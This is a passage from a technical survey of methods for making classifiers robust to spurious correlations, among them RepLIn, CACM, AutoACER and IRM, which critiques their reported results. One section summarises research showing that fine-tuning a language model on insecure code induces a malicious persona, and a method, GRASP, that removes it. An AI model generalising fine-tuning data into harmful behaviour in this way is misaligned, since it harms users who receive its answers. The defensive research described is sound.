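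All models were trained from scratch on five standard benchmarks. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test data and on shifted data. For Camelyon, the shifted data come from a new hospital. For the other benchmarks, they are the group of examples on which the classifier does worst, and in FMoW this group also comes from a later period.

| Benchmark | ERM, ordinary | Generative, ordinary | ERM, shifted | Generative, shifted |
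|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type) | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better under every shift, though on CivilComments their accuracy on unshifted data was eleven points lower. On CelebA, an ordinary classifier trained with equal numbers of examples from each class came within half a point of them under shift.

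Li and colleagues argue that the generative task keeps giving the model something to learn, whereas an ordinary classifier that uses the shortcut to classify the majority correctly soon has almost no error left on those examples. On CivilComments, they found that the majority's influence on the weights quickly vanished in the ordinary model but did not fade in the generative one. Adding text prediction to an ordinary classifier did not help. Accuracy on the worst group was 35.4% with it and 35.7% without.

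The assumption behind this is easier to see in linear discriminant analysis, a simpler generative method. If the features are independent within each class, it weights each one by the difference between the class averages divided by the variance within a class. Suppose the reliable feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The shortcut takes the values 1 and −1 and agrees with the label 90% of the time, so its averages are 0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36. The weights are then in the ratio 1/0.0225 to 0.8/0.36, or 44 to 2.2, so the shortcut has little influence. If the reliable feature's standard deviation rises to 0.6, the ratio is 2.8 to 2.2. In simulations by Li and colleagues, the method did better than ordinary logistic regression on the minority in the first case and worse in the second.

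The method therefore assumes that the reliable feature is also the most consistent one. In the observational Windmill data, B is perfectly consistent with A. Those data contain only the inner parts of the A = 1 blades and the outer parts of the A = 0 blades. A generative model trained only on them would assign a low probability under both classes to a point on the outer part of an A = 1 blade, and the training data would provide no basis for choosing between the classes.

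*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, by Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), studies language models already trained on a large and varied collection of text. Fine-tuning such a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In the paper's causal graph, the intent of whoever assembled the examples is a common cause of the task (insecure code) and a malicious persona. The paper cites an experiment that kept the insecure code but presented it as teaching material, and the harmful answers did not appear.

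Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model twice. After the first run, it finds the largest single direction of change in each adapted weight matrix, which has the form uvᵀ for two vectors u and v of length 1. It then discards the changes and starts again, replacing each gradient g with

g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

This removes the part of each fine-tuning step that points in the direction it found. The model keeps whatever it had already learned about the persona, but fine-tuning can't add more along that direction.

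After ordinary fine-tuning, a coding model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers to 59.1% of general questions. GRASP reduced this to zero, while the share of insecure code on the intended task fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. A second test used examples of financial advice from Reddit, most of it with a right-wing slant. The probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning, and to 0.397 with GRASP.

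The calculation finds the persona only if the persona changes the weights in the same direction in every example, the task spreads its changes over many directions, and the persona's effect is much larger than the task's. The last condition matters most. If the task produced the direction of largest change, GRASP would remove part of the task, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the direction before removing it. They expect the persona's effect to be large because the persona and the task were roughly independent in the original training text, so the model assigns a low probability to their constant pairing. GRASP needs no counterexamples in the fine-tuning data, but it relies on earlier data in which the association did not hold.

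## Enforcing independence on interventional samples

Unlike a higher learning rate or a generative classifier, the penalty in the linear model uses the causal graph. It requires the representations of the two attributes to be uncorrelated on interventional examples. Sreekumar and Boddeti extend this idea to neural networks in a training method called RepLIn ("Representation Learning from Interventional data"). The network computes one representation, F_A, for attribute A and another, F_B, for attribute B. A linear layer predicts each attribute from its own representation.

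### Measuring dependence

For neural networks, zero covariance is too weak a requirement. Suppose one representation takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the other is its square. Their covariance is zero, although the first determines the second. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026), which compares ways of learning representations without labels, found more remaining dependence in methods that control only variances and covariances than in its own method.

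RepLIn therefore minimises the measure that gave the dependence scores on Windmill, the normalised form of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced HSIC in 2005. It needs a kernel, a function that gives a similarity score for any two values. The Gaussian kernel, for example, gives 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. We score every pair among N examples by the similarity of their F_A, which gives an N × N table K, and then by the similarity of their F_B, which gives a second table L. We then centre both tables, so that every row and column averages zero, and multiply them entry by entry:

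HSIC(F_A, F_B) = (1 / (N − 1)²) × Σ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ

With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, this is zero only if the two representations are independent.

Since HSIC has no upper limit, Sreekumar and Boddeti divide it by the dependence of each representation on itself:

NHSIC(F_A, F_B) = HSIC(F_A, F_B) / √(HSIC(F_A, F_A) × HSIC(F_B, F_B))

This normalised version is about 0.46 for the representation and its square if the kernel is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between two values.

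NHSIC is easier to interpret for yes-or-no attributes. If both representations are perfect, with one value for "yes" and another for "no", NHSIC equals the squared correlation between the two attributes, whichever kernel we use. In the pneumonia example, it is 0.20 in observational data and zero once a coin toss decides who has fluid.

### The three losses

RepLIn minimises the sum

prediction loss + λ_dep × dependence loss + λ_self × self-dependence loss

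where λ_dep and λ_self are weights that the person training the network chooses. The prediction loss is the usual average error on all the examples. Without the other two terms, RepLIn would be ERM.

The dependence loss is the NHSIC between the representation of the attribute intervened on and that of its parent, summed over parents if there are several. It uses only interventional examples. On observational examples, even perfect representations of inflammation and fluid have an NHSIC of 0.20, so penalising dependence there would make the representations less accurate.

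A network can also reduce the dependence loss by discarding information, for example by filling F_A with noise. The prediction loss discourages this, but it only preserves the information needed for the current predictions. The self-dependence loss therefore measures how strongly each representation depends on its own label, on observational and interventional examples alike. For a graph with k attributes it is

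1 − (sum of NHSIC(representation, label) over the attributes) / 2k

This term uses a linear kernel, which multiplies the two values together, so it detects only linear dependence and gives a cautious estimate. A measure used to remove dependence should detect every kind, but one used to increase dependence can be limited to the kind that a linear layer can use.

Sreekumar and Boddeti acknowledge that the last two losses partly conflict. If B always equals A in the observational data, a representation of B depends on A's label as strongly as a representation of A does. The self-dependence loss on those examples is therefore no higher for a network that uses the shortcut.

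They studied the balance with a linear network and artificial inputs of 100 numbers, which mixed two ten-number attributes, A and B, with 80 irrelevant numbers. A's signal was noisy enough that B's helped predict A. They trained the network with 27,748 random combinations of λ_dep and λ_self. With λ_self at 0.001, raising λ_dep from 0.001 to 1 reduced the interventional error only from 1.89 to 1.76. Raising λ_self alone narrowed the gap between interventional and observational error even when λ_dep was almost zero, although the observational error rose.

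The lowest interventional error was 0.4, compared with the 0.25 they calculate for a robust model. They don't find this surprising, because they had shown that a linear model can't become fully robust if any of its training data are observational. But that proof covers only ERM, and the independence penalty was supposed to overcome this limit. *Entangled by Design* (2026) reaches a similar result for models that receive a table of examples with each question. Regularisation cannot eliminate their reliance on a misleading column while that column is correlated with the target in the examples. RepLIn has an advantage because its dependence loss uses examples in which the correlation is already broken, but its prediction loss still includes the observational examples.

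Low dependence was also a poor guide to the best setting. With λ_dep held at its best value, the interventional error fell steeply and then rose again as λ_self increased, while the dependence between the representations stayed close to zero throughout. Choosing the weights well therefore requires additional interventional examples that the network has not trained on.

### Results on Windmill

The main comparison uses the Windmill dataset, where the correct rule for A follows eight bent blades and the shortcut is the distance from the centre. Sreekumar and Boddeti trained on 40,000 examples and repeated each run with five random seeds. RepLIn used no dependence loss for the first 3,300 of 5,000 passes through the data, then gradually increased the weight of that loss until almost the end of training.

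Apart from ERM and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the comparison includes five methods designed for data from several sources or for new conditions:

- GroupDRO minimises the error on whichever predefined group of examples currently has the highest error.
- Fish favours changes to the weights that reduce the error in all sources, by bringing the gradients from different sources into line.
- SAGM looks for weights that can change slightly without much increase in error.
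- DiWA averages the weights of separately trained networks, of which there were 20 for each seed.
- TEP starts from the same 20 networks and leaves some of them out.

The table gives the accuracy in per cent for A on interventional data.

| Method | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.87 | 59.52 | 60.15 |
| ERM with resampling | 73.70 | 71.03 | 70.20 |
| IRM | 78.24 | 76.28 | 71.75 |
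| Fish | 77.23 | 76.42 | 73.92 |
| GroupDRO | 80.10 | 77.40 | 71.86 |
| SAGM | 76.43 | 79.86 | 72.81 |
| DiWA | 76.61 | 75.83 | 73.39 |
| TEP | 58.68 | 58.52 | 59.23 |
| RepLIn | 87.94 | 73.63 | 67.52 |
| RepLIn with resampling | 88.46 | 86.38 | 78.41 |

RepLIn with resampling has the highest accuracy in every column, and its lead over the next-best method shrinks from 8.4 points to 6.5 and then 4.5. Smaller differences in the table mean little. For example, at β = 0.5 both kinds of data already have equal weight, so resampling only separates them into different batches. Yet ERM scored three points lower with resampling.

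Without resampling, RepLIn falls behind five of the other methods at β = 0.05 and six at β = 0.01, including resampled ERM. The paper says that RepLIn beats every baseline at every β, but only the resampled version does.

A likely reason is that the dependence loss is hard to measure on few examples. At β = 0.01, an ordinary batch of 1,000 examples contains about ten interventional ones. In a sample of N examples, two independent attributes have an average squared correlation of 1/(N − 1) by chance alone. That is 0.11 for ten examples but only 0.0025 for 400, the total number of interventional examples at that share. In the small batches, much of the loss therefore trains the network to remove dependence that arises only by chance.

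The relative drop gives a different ranking. At β = 0.5, it was 0.02 for GroupDRO and 0.07 for resampled RepLIn. GroupDRO's drop was small because it did worse on both observational and interventional data. It classified only 82.0% of observational examples correctly, compared with 94.5% for resampled ERM and 95.6% for resampled RepLIn. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found that GroupDRO fails on large networks without strong regularisation, because such networks can fit every group's training examples perfectly. With stronger regularisation, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points in their tests on images and text.

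To see how much information about B remained in F_A, Sreekumar and Boddeti compared the distributions of F_A for interventional examples with the same A but different B. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. At β = 0.5, the average divergence was 0.44 for resampled ERM, 0.36 for Fish and 0.18 for resampled RepLIn. RepLIn had removed much but not all of the information about B.

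It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the dependence loss. The Windmill comparison has no version of RepLIn without the self-dependence loss, and that loss narrowed the gap by itself in the linear experiment. The networks also differed slightly, although the main text describes them as the same. The ERM networks computed one number for each attribute, while RepLIn computed two and scaled them to lie on a circle, because independence was difficult to enforce between single numbers. The second number alone should make little difference, since the layers around it are linear, but the scaling is nonlinear and might affect the results.

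### A graph with five attributes

The next experiment has more attributes and more interventions. A and B are independent coin flips, and the other three attributes follow from them:

C := A or B

D := A and B

E := C and not B

Each attribute passes through its own random network, which produces a noisy signal, and the five signals side by side form the input. Sreekumar and Boddeti collected interventional data by setting C, D and E by coin toss, one at a time. Each training batch contained either observational data or data from a single intervention, so the dependence loss applied to one intervened attribute and its parents at a time.

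In the observational data, D is true when A and B are both true, and E is true when A is true and B is false. A therefore always equals "D or E", and a network could use this shortcut to predict A without using A's own signal. After an intervention on C, the shortcut is right whenever B is true and half the time when B is false, for an accuracy of 75%. After an intervention on D or E, its accuracy is 62.5%.

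The table gives the accuracy in per cent for A, first for resampled ERM and then for resampled RepLIn.

| Attribute set | β = 0.5 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 79.71 → 95.37 | 76.22 → 78.77 | 73.97 → 72.15 | 73.56 → 73.74 |
| D | 79.65 → 95.49 | 75.47 → 77.76 | 71.76 → 71.20 | 70.27 → 68.80 |
| E | 86.63 → 96.71 | 81.90 → 84.68 | 76.20 → 75.01 | 73.46 → 71.52 |

When interventional data are scarce, ERM performs about as well under interventions on C as a classifier that uses only the shortcut. It does better than that classifier under interventions on D and E, so it must also use other information, perhaps some of A's own signal.

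At β = 0.5, RepLIn improves the prediction of A by 10 to 16 points and of B by 7 to 16. At β = 0.3, the gains are all below three points. RepLIn is behind in five of the six comparisons across A and B at β = 0.1, and in four at β = 0.05, usually by one or two points. Both methods used resampling, which didn't prevent RepLIn from falling behind.

On the project's web page, Sreekumar and Boddeti recommend RepLIn especially for people who can anticipate an intervention but have very few interventional samples. The Windmill results support that advice as long as the user resamples, but in the five-attribute experiment, RepLIn helped only when interventional samples were plentiful.

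### When the intervention or the graph is wrong

RepLIn requires specifying which examples are interventional, which attribute was intervened on, and which attributes are its parents. This information isn't always available. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) notes that in biology and robotics, researchers may not know at all which variables an experiment changed, and that genomic perturbations are imperfect interventions.

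Other methods need less information. *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings* (Alimisis and Diou, 2026) learns a representation of the intervention itself from pairs of images, with no additional supervision. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* uses the range of values that attributes can take together. On Windmill, for example, an observational point with A = 1 is never in the outer ring, while an interventional one can be. But its goal is to recover the underlying attributes from raw data rather than to predict attributes that already have labels.

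An imperfect intervention leaves some dependence between the attributes. For the drug that halves the chance of an effusion in pneumonia patients, the NHSIC between perfect representations would be 0.055, so a network could reduce the dependence loss by making its representations slightly less accurate. Sreekumar and Boddeti expect RepLIn to remain useful in such cases but did not test this.

They also consider a graph with a reversed arrow. Suppose inflammation causes fluid but the graph shows the opposite. The graph doesn't list inflammation as a parent of fluid, so RepLIn applies no dependence loss when someone sets fluid. The user loses the benefit of the method, but the mistake does no further damage.

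The RepLIn paper doesn't discuss the opposite mistake, which is worse. If fluid really caused inflammation but the graph had the arrow from inflammation to fluid, setting fluid by coin toss would leave the two attributes dependent. With the figures from the reversed pneumonia model, the NHSIC between perfect representations would be 0.31, higher than in the observational data, so RepLIn would penalise the network for representing both attributes correctly.

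A user can check for this before training, because RepLIn already needs labels for both attributes, and the labels on the interventional examples show whether the attributes are independent. For yes-or-no attributes, the usual chi-squared statistic is the number of examples times the squared correlation. With 400 examples, it would average about 22 for the drug and 126 for the reversed arrow, both above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. Researchers already use interventions in a similar way. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, describe a common procedure that works out part of the graph from observational data and then uses interventions to orient the remaining arrows.

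If the labels are independent, the arrow could still be missing, but then the dependence loss is harmless. The check doesn't show whether the intervention also changed something else in the input, as a chest tube does.

### Training on interventional examples alone

Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include the simple alternative of training a network only on the interventional examples. This omission is surprising because a proof in an appendix shows that ERM becomes fully robust in the linear model only when β is 1.

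At β = 0.5, Windmill has 20,000 interventional examples, in which the distance from the centre carries no information about A. If a network trained on these alone scored 88% or more, the observational examples would have contributed nothing to RepLIn's interventional accuracy. ERM's 76.87% doesn't show how such a network would score, because ERM also trained on 20,000 observational examples in which the shortcut always works. The same doubt applies to the five-attribute experiment, where RepLIn made large gains only when half the data were interventional.

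At β = 0.01, the observational examples are more likely to matter. There are 400 interventional points, about 50 for each of the eight bent blades, while the observational data contain thousands of points on the inner part of every A = 1 blade and the outer part of every A = 0 blade. RepLIn may have reached 78% by learning those parts from the observational data and the rest from the interventional data. Training a network on the 400 interventional points alone would test this.

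## Image and text experiments with interventions made by resampling

Sreekumar and Boddeti could intervene on Windmill by changing one of the equations that generated it. Nobody has such equations for photographs or online comments, so several research groups have built causal relations into existing data by choosing which labelled examples to include.

### Choosing photographs to fit a graph

Sreekumar and Boddeti used CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each, and built a dataset in which smiling "causes" gender. For each observational example, they first drew a value for smiling, which was "yes" 60% of the time. They then drew a gender with probabilities that depended on smiling, and picked a photograph with those two labels. For interventional examples, they drew the gender without regard to smiling. (This is separate from the resampling used in training,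 which gives interventional examples more weight.)

The procedure amounts to sorting the photographs into four piles, one for each combination of labels, and deciding how often to draw from each pile. The faces in each pile stay the same, so P(X | A, B) does too. Only P(B | A) changes. It is replaced by a distribution Q(B) that does not depend on A, which makes some combinations of labels more common and others rarer. The coin toss for fluid had the same effect in the pneumonia model.

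The arrow from smiling to gender exists only in this procedure. Sreekumar and Boddeti say the true relation between the two is unknown. They could have produced the same observational sample by drawing gender first.

Resampling imitates an intervention imperfectly because the piles differ in more than the two labels. In photographs, hair and hats vary with gender, whereas the noise in the pneumonia model was independent of the attributes. Sreekumar and Boddeti acknowledge this and regard it as an added difficulty for their method. If men and women alike smiled more in pictures taken at parties, a party background would also predict smiling both before and after the intervention on gender, so the test could not expose a classifier that relied on it.

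The experiment used 30,000 images for training and 15,000 for testing. A network pretrained on general photographs converted each image into features, and only small layers on top of it were trained. The relative drop in accuracy was 4 to 7 percentage points lower for RepLIn than for resampled ERM at every interventional share tested. The rank correlation between dependence and relative drop was 0.86, compared with 0.81 on Windmill. These relative drops don't show how high the interventional accuracy was.

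Sreekumar and Boddeti also mapped which parts of an image influenced each method's prediction, using pictures of smiling people that RepLIn classified correctly and resampled ERM did not. ERM relied on areas such as hair and a cap, while RepLIn relied more on the area around the lips. The choice of pictures favours RepLIn, but the maps suggest why ERM misclassified them.

The text experiment used CivilComments, a set of online forum comments that people had labelled for toxicity and for the groups mentioned. The labels "female" and "toxic" always had the same value in the observational sample but were independent in the interventional sample. RepLIn again had a smaller drop than resampled ERM, although it reduced the dependence less as the share of interventional data approached 1%.

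The intervention set toxicity, which was also the target. The theorems about stable predictors assume that nobody intervenes on the target, so they don't cover this test. Even so, resampling makes the two labels independent, regardless of which one we say was set.

### Several misleading attributes at once

Real data may contain several misleading attributes, each related to the target in a different way. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) work out which independence condition a classifier should satisfy for each attribute. In their model, hidden features of the input cause the target, while the recorded attributes affect the input but not the target. A condition is correct if the hidden features themselves satisfy it.

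| Relation between attribute and target | Are the hidden features independent of the attribute? | Are they independent given the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Yes | Yes |
| Target causes attribute | No | Yes |
| Common cause | Yes | No |
| Selection | No | Yes |

If the target causes the attribute, the hidden features are linked to the attribute through the target, and holding the target fixed removes that link. If the target and the attribute share a common cause instead, holding the target fixed creates a link between the hidden features and the attribute, as it did between a review's topic and its author's enthusiasm among reviews with the same number of votes.

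Neither column contains "yes" in every row, and adding the data source to the conditions doesn't help. Kaur and colleagues conclude that no single independence condition suits every relation. They also prove that a classifier violating a correct condition will have a different error in some population where the association has changed. Satisfying every condition doesn't guarantee robustness, because an unrecorded attribute can also mislead the classifier.

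The impossibility result depends on the input causing the target. An appendix to the paper covers the opposite case, in which the target causes the features, as when a disease causes the features seen in an X-ray. In that case, independence given the target is correct for all four relations.

In the paper's method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), the user specifies how each attribute relates to the target, and CACM derives the conditions from this. It then adds a penalty to the training error when outputs differ between groups that should have similar outputs. For example, if the label determined the colour of an image, CACM compares the outputs for red and green images with the same label and from the same source.

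Kaur and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with two classes. Colour matched the class in 90% of images from one training source and 80% from the other, but in only 10% of test images. They also rotated the digits by 15° and 60° in training and by 90° in the test. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so the best possible score was 75%.

The second dataset contained photographs of toys in five categories. The lighting was correlated with the category in training, and the viewing angle changed between sources. The third was the set of land birds and waterbirds, in which 95% of the training birds had a matching background. In a harder version, half of the training images were darkened and rain was added to every test image. The table gives accuracy in per cent, which for the birds is accuracy on the worst group.

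| What changes | ERM | Best of 14 other methods | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: colour | 30.9 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| Digits: rotation | 61.9 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Digits: both | 25.2 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Toys: lighting | 65.5 | 66.7 | 85.4 |
| Toys: viewing angle | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Toys: both | 64.0 | 64.2 | 69.6 |
| Birds: background | 66.0 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Birds: background and weather | 37.0 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

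CACM's lead is largest where a single attribute depends on the label. When both attributes of the digits changed, its score of 54.1% was the highest but only four points better than guessing.

On the digits and toys, CACM also had labels for colour and lighting that the other methods did not receive. To check whether this explained its lead, Kaur and colleagues defined the other methods' sources using both attributes in the harder bird test. The best of them scored 57.7%, well below CACM's 70.5%. The table for this check lists 84.5% for CACM, but that is its score on the original birds. All the methods were tuned on examples from the test distribution, so the scores depend on having labelled data from the new conditions.

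The experiment on toys with changing lighting also compared correct and incorrect independence conditions. Accuracy was 72.7% when the penalty required unconditional independence from lighting, 76.2% when it required independence given the source, 79.7% given the category, and 85.4% given both. Only the last condition is correct, because each source showed different individual toys. Every incorrect condition still beat ERM's 65.5%, so even a wrong penalty helped when its strength was well chosen. With a stronger penalty, accuracy fell below 40% under the condition that used only the source but hardly changed under the correct one.

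The user therefore has to know how each attribute relates to the target. A statistical test can show whether the two are related, but in general it can't distinguish causation from a common cause or selection.

### Matching a classifier to estimated effects

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, avoid sorting attributes into kinds. Their method, AutoACER, first estimates how much each attribute affects the label:

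t = P(Y = 1 | attribute set to 1) − P(Y = 1 | attribute set to 0)

It then trains the classifier so that its output changes by about t when the attribute changes, by penalising the squared difference between t and the actual change. This requires copies of the inputs with the attribute edited. For a set of tweets, the language model GPT-3 made these copies by changing the clues to the author's race.

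Estimating t is possible in principle when annotators label a text after reading only that text. The attribute can then affect the label only through the text x, so

P(Y | attribute set to a) = Σ P(Y | x) × P(x | attribute set to a)

where the sum runs over all texts. In practice, the estimates get worse as the correlation in the training data rises. The table shows the estimated effect of a misleading attribute at four levels of agreement between it and the label or other variable that it was correlated with. The true effect is zero in the first three rows, and Kumar and colleagues expect it to be zero in the other two.

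| Data | 50% agreement | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences, common cause recorded | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Synthetic sentences, common cause hidden | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Digits (rotation) | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Tweets (race) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| CivilComments (race) | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

For the tweets and comments, the experiments raised the agreement between attribute and label by discarding examples in which the two differed. The dataset with 50% agreement is therefore almost twice as large as the one with 99%, and some of the deterioration along those rows may come from having less data.

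Despite these errors, AutoACER did well. On the synthetic sentences with a hidden common cause, it had the highest average accuracy across examples where the association held and examples where it failed, at every level of agreement. On the digits and tweets, it was about as accurate as ERM, but its predictions changed less when the attribute changed. Another method, which trains on edited copies, was more accurate on the tweets, but its output depended on race more than ERM's did.

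On CivilComments, no method's output changed by more than about 0.10, and AutoACER's hardly changed. The edits only deleted words on a handmade list, so the result shows that the outputs are insensitive to those words, but not necessarily to subtler references to a group.

Kumar and colleagues use a theorem to explain why the method tolerates bad estimates. In a linear model with one causal and one misleading attribute, the classifier that uses only the causal attribute has the lowest loss as long as that attribute's estimated effect is larger than the misleading one's. But the theorem concerns a different penalty from the method's, one that divides the size of each attribute's weights by its estimated effect. The theorem's condition also fails in the experiment with the common cause hidden and 99% agreement, where the estimated effects were 0.70 for the misleading attribute and 0.29 for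 the causal one.

The formula for the penalty suggests a simpler explanation. Let d be the rise in the classifier's output when the attribute changes from 0 to 1. As printed, the formula subtracts the same t in whichever direction the edit goes. The penalty is then (d − t)² for inputs that start at 1 and (−d − t)² for inputs that start at 0. If half of the inputs start at each value, the average is

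d² + t²

which is smallest when d is zero, whatever the estimate. This would explain why the classifier remained insensitive to the attribute even when Kumar and colleagues deliberately set t to 1. It would also mean that the penalty suppresses attributes that really do affect the label. The explanation fails if their program reverses the sign of t for edits in the other direction.

### Which shortcuts IRM removed from text

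CACM and AutoACER need labels for the misleading attributes. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs only data sources in which the attributes' association with the label differs, because it looks for a predictor that is optimal in all of them. Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on the nine text datasets where ERM's accuracy had collapsed when they reversed the shortcut. In the versions where the label determined the inserted words, the words matched the label 70% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. The table gives IRM's accuracy in per cent before and after the reversal.

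| Source of the shortcut | Amazon reviews | AG News | IMDB plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes feature | 75.8 → 67.2 | 76.9 → 79.8 | 79.0 → 72.8 |
| Common cause | 83.3 → 63.8 | 74.5 → 69.9 | 71.8 → 69.1 |
| Selection | 78.8 → 72.1 | 88.1 → 83.6 | 71.6 → 70.1 |

After the reversal, IRM was 7 to 58 points more accurate than ERM in all nine cases, though it was 2 to 12 points less accurate before. Even a small difference between the sources usually helped, but with no difference IRM could not detect the shortcut. Only the last layer of the language model was trainable, so the experiment doesn't test for the failures that Rosenfeld and colleagues predict for more flexible models.

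Two further tests used less artificial shortcuts. In one, a classifier predicted a person's profession from a short biography, choosing between a mostly male and a mostly female occupation. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the biographies so that the person's gender matched the profession's usual gender in 99% of cases in one training source, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy was 43% with ERM and 79% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are the most alike, IRM raised accuracy from 8% to 47%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

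In the other test, they replaced actors' names in 5% of film reviews, using Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. A misleading name then lowered ERM's accuracy by 18.6 points on average. With a strong IRM penalty, the average loss was only 4.9 points, but accuracy fell by 14.8 points on negative reviews with Freeman's name and rose by 5.1 points on positive reviews with Sandler's. IRM had weakened the classifier's response to Freeman's name and reversed its response to Sandler's. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the language model already had unequal associations with the two actors. The strong penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%.

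### When a hidden cause becomes more common

Grunenwald and colleagues point out that a hidden cause can make the best predictor vary between environments even when the causal mechanism is stable, contrary to what IRM assumes. Suppose a germ causes both inflamed lungs and sore throats, but nobody records who has been exposed to it. Inflamed lungs occur in 50% of exposed people and 10% of others, and sore throats occur in 80% of exposed people and 20% of others. The two symptoms are otherwise unrelated. In a city where half the population has been exposed, 42% of people with a sore throat have inflamed lungs, compared with 22% in a city where a tenth has been exposed.

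The germ acts in the same way in both cities, but the best prediction from a sore throat differs between them. IRM would therefore treat the sore throat as unstable, and could find a useful predictor only if the input contained other evidence that didn't depend on how common exposure was. In their experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues kept the hidden cause equally common in both sources and varied only how closely the inserted words followed it. If the effect of the hidden cause on the target had varied instead, IRM would have had no stable relation to find.

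A similar problem arises when the target causes the input and the target's frequency changes. Suppose the word "murder" appears in 60% of thriller plots and 10% of romance plots. A film with the word in its plot then has an 86% chance of being a thriller if the two genres are equally common, but only a 60% chance if a fifth of the films are thrillers. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the genres balanced to avoid this problem. Data from two hospitals with different rates of pneumonia would not be balanced this way.

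### From constructed correlations to natural ones

Researchers who construct a correlation control its strength and origin. If accuracy collapses when they reverse it, they know the classifier relied on that correlation, which they can rarely establish with data as collected. They can also repeat the test at several strengths to see where a training method stops working.

But these experiments don't show how much a classifier would rely on the same attribute in natural data. In the biographies, words about the profession predicted the label so well that Grunenwald and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels to make gender a competitive shortcut. When the task was instead to choose among six professions, ERM still scored 70.6% in a single run after the reversal, and only about a quarter of its answers followed the misleading gender cue.

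Natural data sources may also not differ in a way that helps IRM. Grunenwald and colleagues cite an earlier study of IRM on judging whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the sources were natural genres of text, and more when the researchers had built the sources to differ in a known bias. Inserted words are also easier to isolate than the gradual differences in style and vocabulary between real collections of text.

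Researchers choose the causal graph when they construct a correlation, but have to infer it when the correlation occurs naturally. For CivilComments, Sreekumar and Boddeti made toxicity depend on whether a comment was labeled "female". Kaur and colleagues attribute the link between demographic groups and toxicity to a common cause, while Kumar and colleagues assume that a group can affect the label only through the text that annotators read. CACM would impose unconditional independence if the association has a common cause, but independence conditional on the toxicity label if it came from selecting comments.

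## Editing inputs to create interventional data

Resampling can make rare combinations of attributes more common, but it can't supply a combination that never occurs. If every patient with inflamed lungs has fluid and nobody else does, the dataset has no X-rays showing inflammation without fluid or fluid without inflammation. If intervening on the patients is also impossible, the remaining option is to create the missing examples by editing existing X-rays or generating new ones.

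### What a counterfactual pair adds

In the X-ray model, each film is X := h(A, B, W), where W covers factors such as the patient's build and the machine's settings. A fresh interventional sample is a film of a new patient, with a new W, and a coin toss decides B. In a counterfactual pair, both films show the same patient with the same A and W, and only B differs. Nobody has both films, so someone has to make the second by editing the first.

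In the linear model, the input was S₁ := A + N₁ and S₂ := B + N₂, and the prediction of A was aS₁ + bS₂. If an edit raises B by δ and changes nothing else, the prediction changes by bδ. The target A hasn't changed, so the prediction shouldn't either, which requires b = 0. A single pair of original and edited examples is enough to establish this because the noise is the same in both and cancels. With fresh interventional samples the noise doesn't cancel, and least squares on 100 of them would typically misestimate b by about 0.05.

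An edit can instead flip the label by changing the target and leaving everything else alone. If we edit every training example this way and keep the originals, each feature that the edits left untouched appears equally often with both labels, so it can't predict the target by itself. This applies even to features nobody has thought of, whereas setting an attribute by coin toss removes only that attribute's associations.

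An edit that removes the inflammation but keeps the fluid does not show what would happen to a real patient. Inflammation causes fluid, so many patients with both would have had neither if their lungs had not become inflamed. The edit is in effect an intervention on both attributes at once.

### Generated images

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built an image generator whose structure follows a causal graph. Three networks each receive a class label and random noise. One produces the object's outline as a mask M, another its texture F, and the third a background B. A fixed formula combines them pixel by pixel:

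X := M × F + (1 − M) × B

During the generator's training, all three networks receive the same label. After training, each can receive a different label, which produces images such as an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry. A classifier then learns to predict the label given to one of the networks, usually the shape network.

They tested this on handwritten digits whose colours or textures matched the digit in training but were random in the test. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, where guessing scores 10%.

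| Training | Digit colour | Digit and background colour | Digit and background texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 35.9 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| With ordinary generated images | 40.7 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
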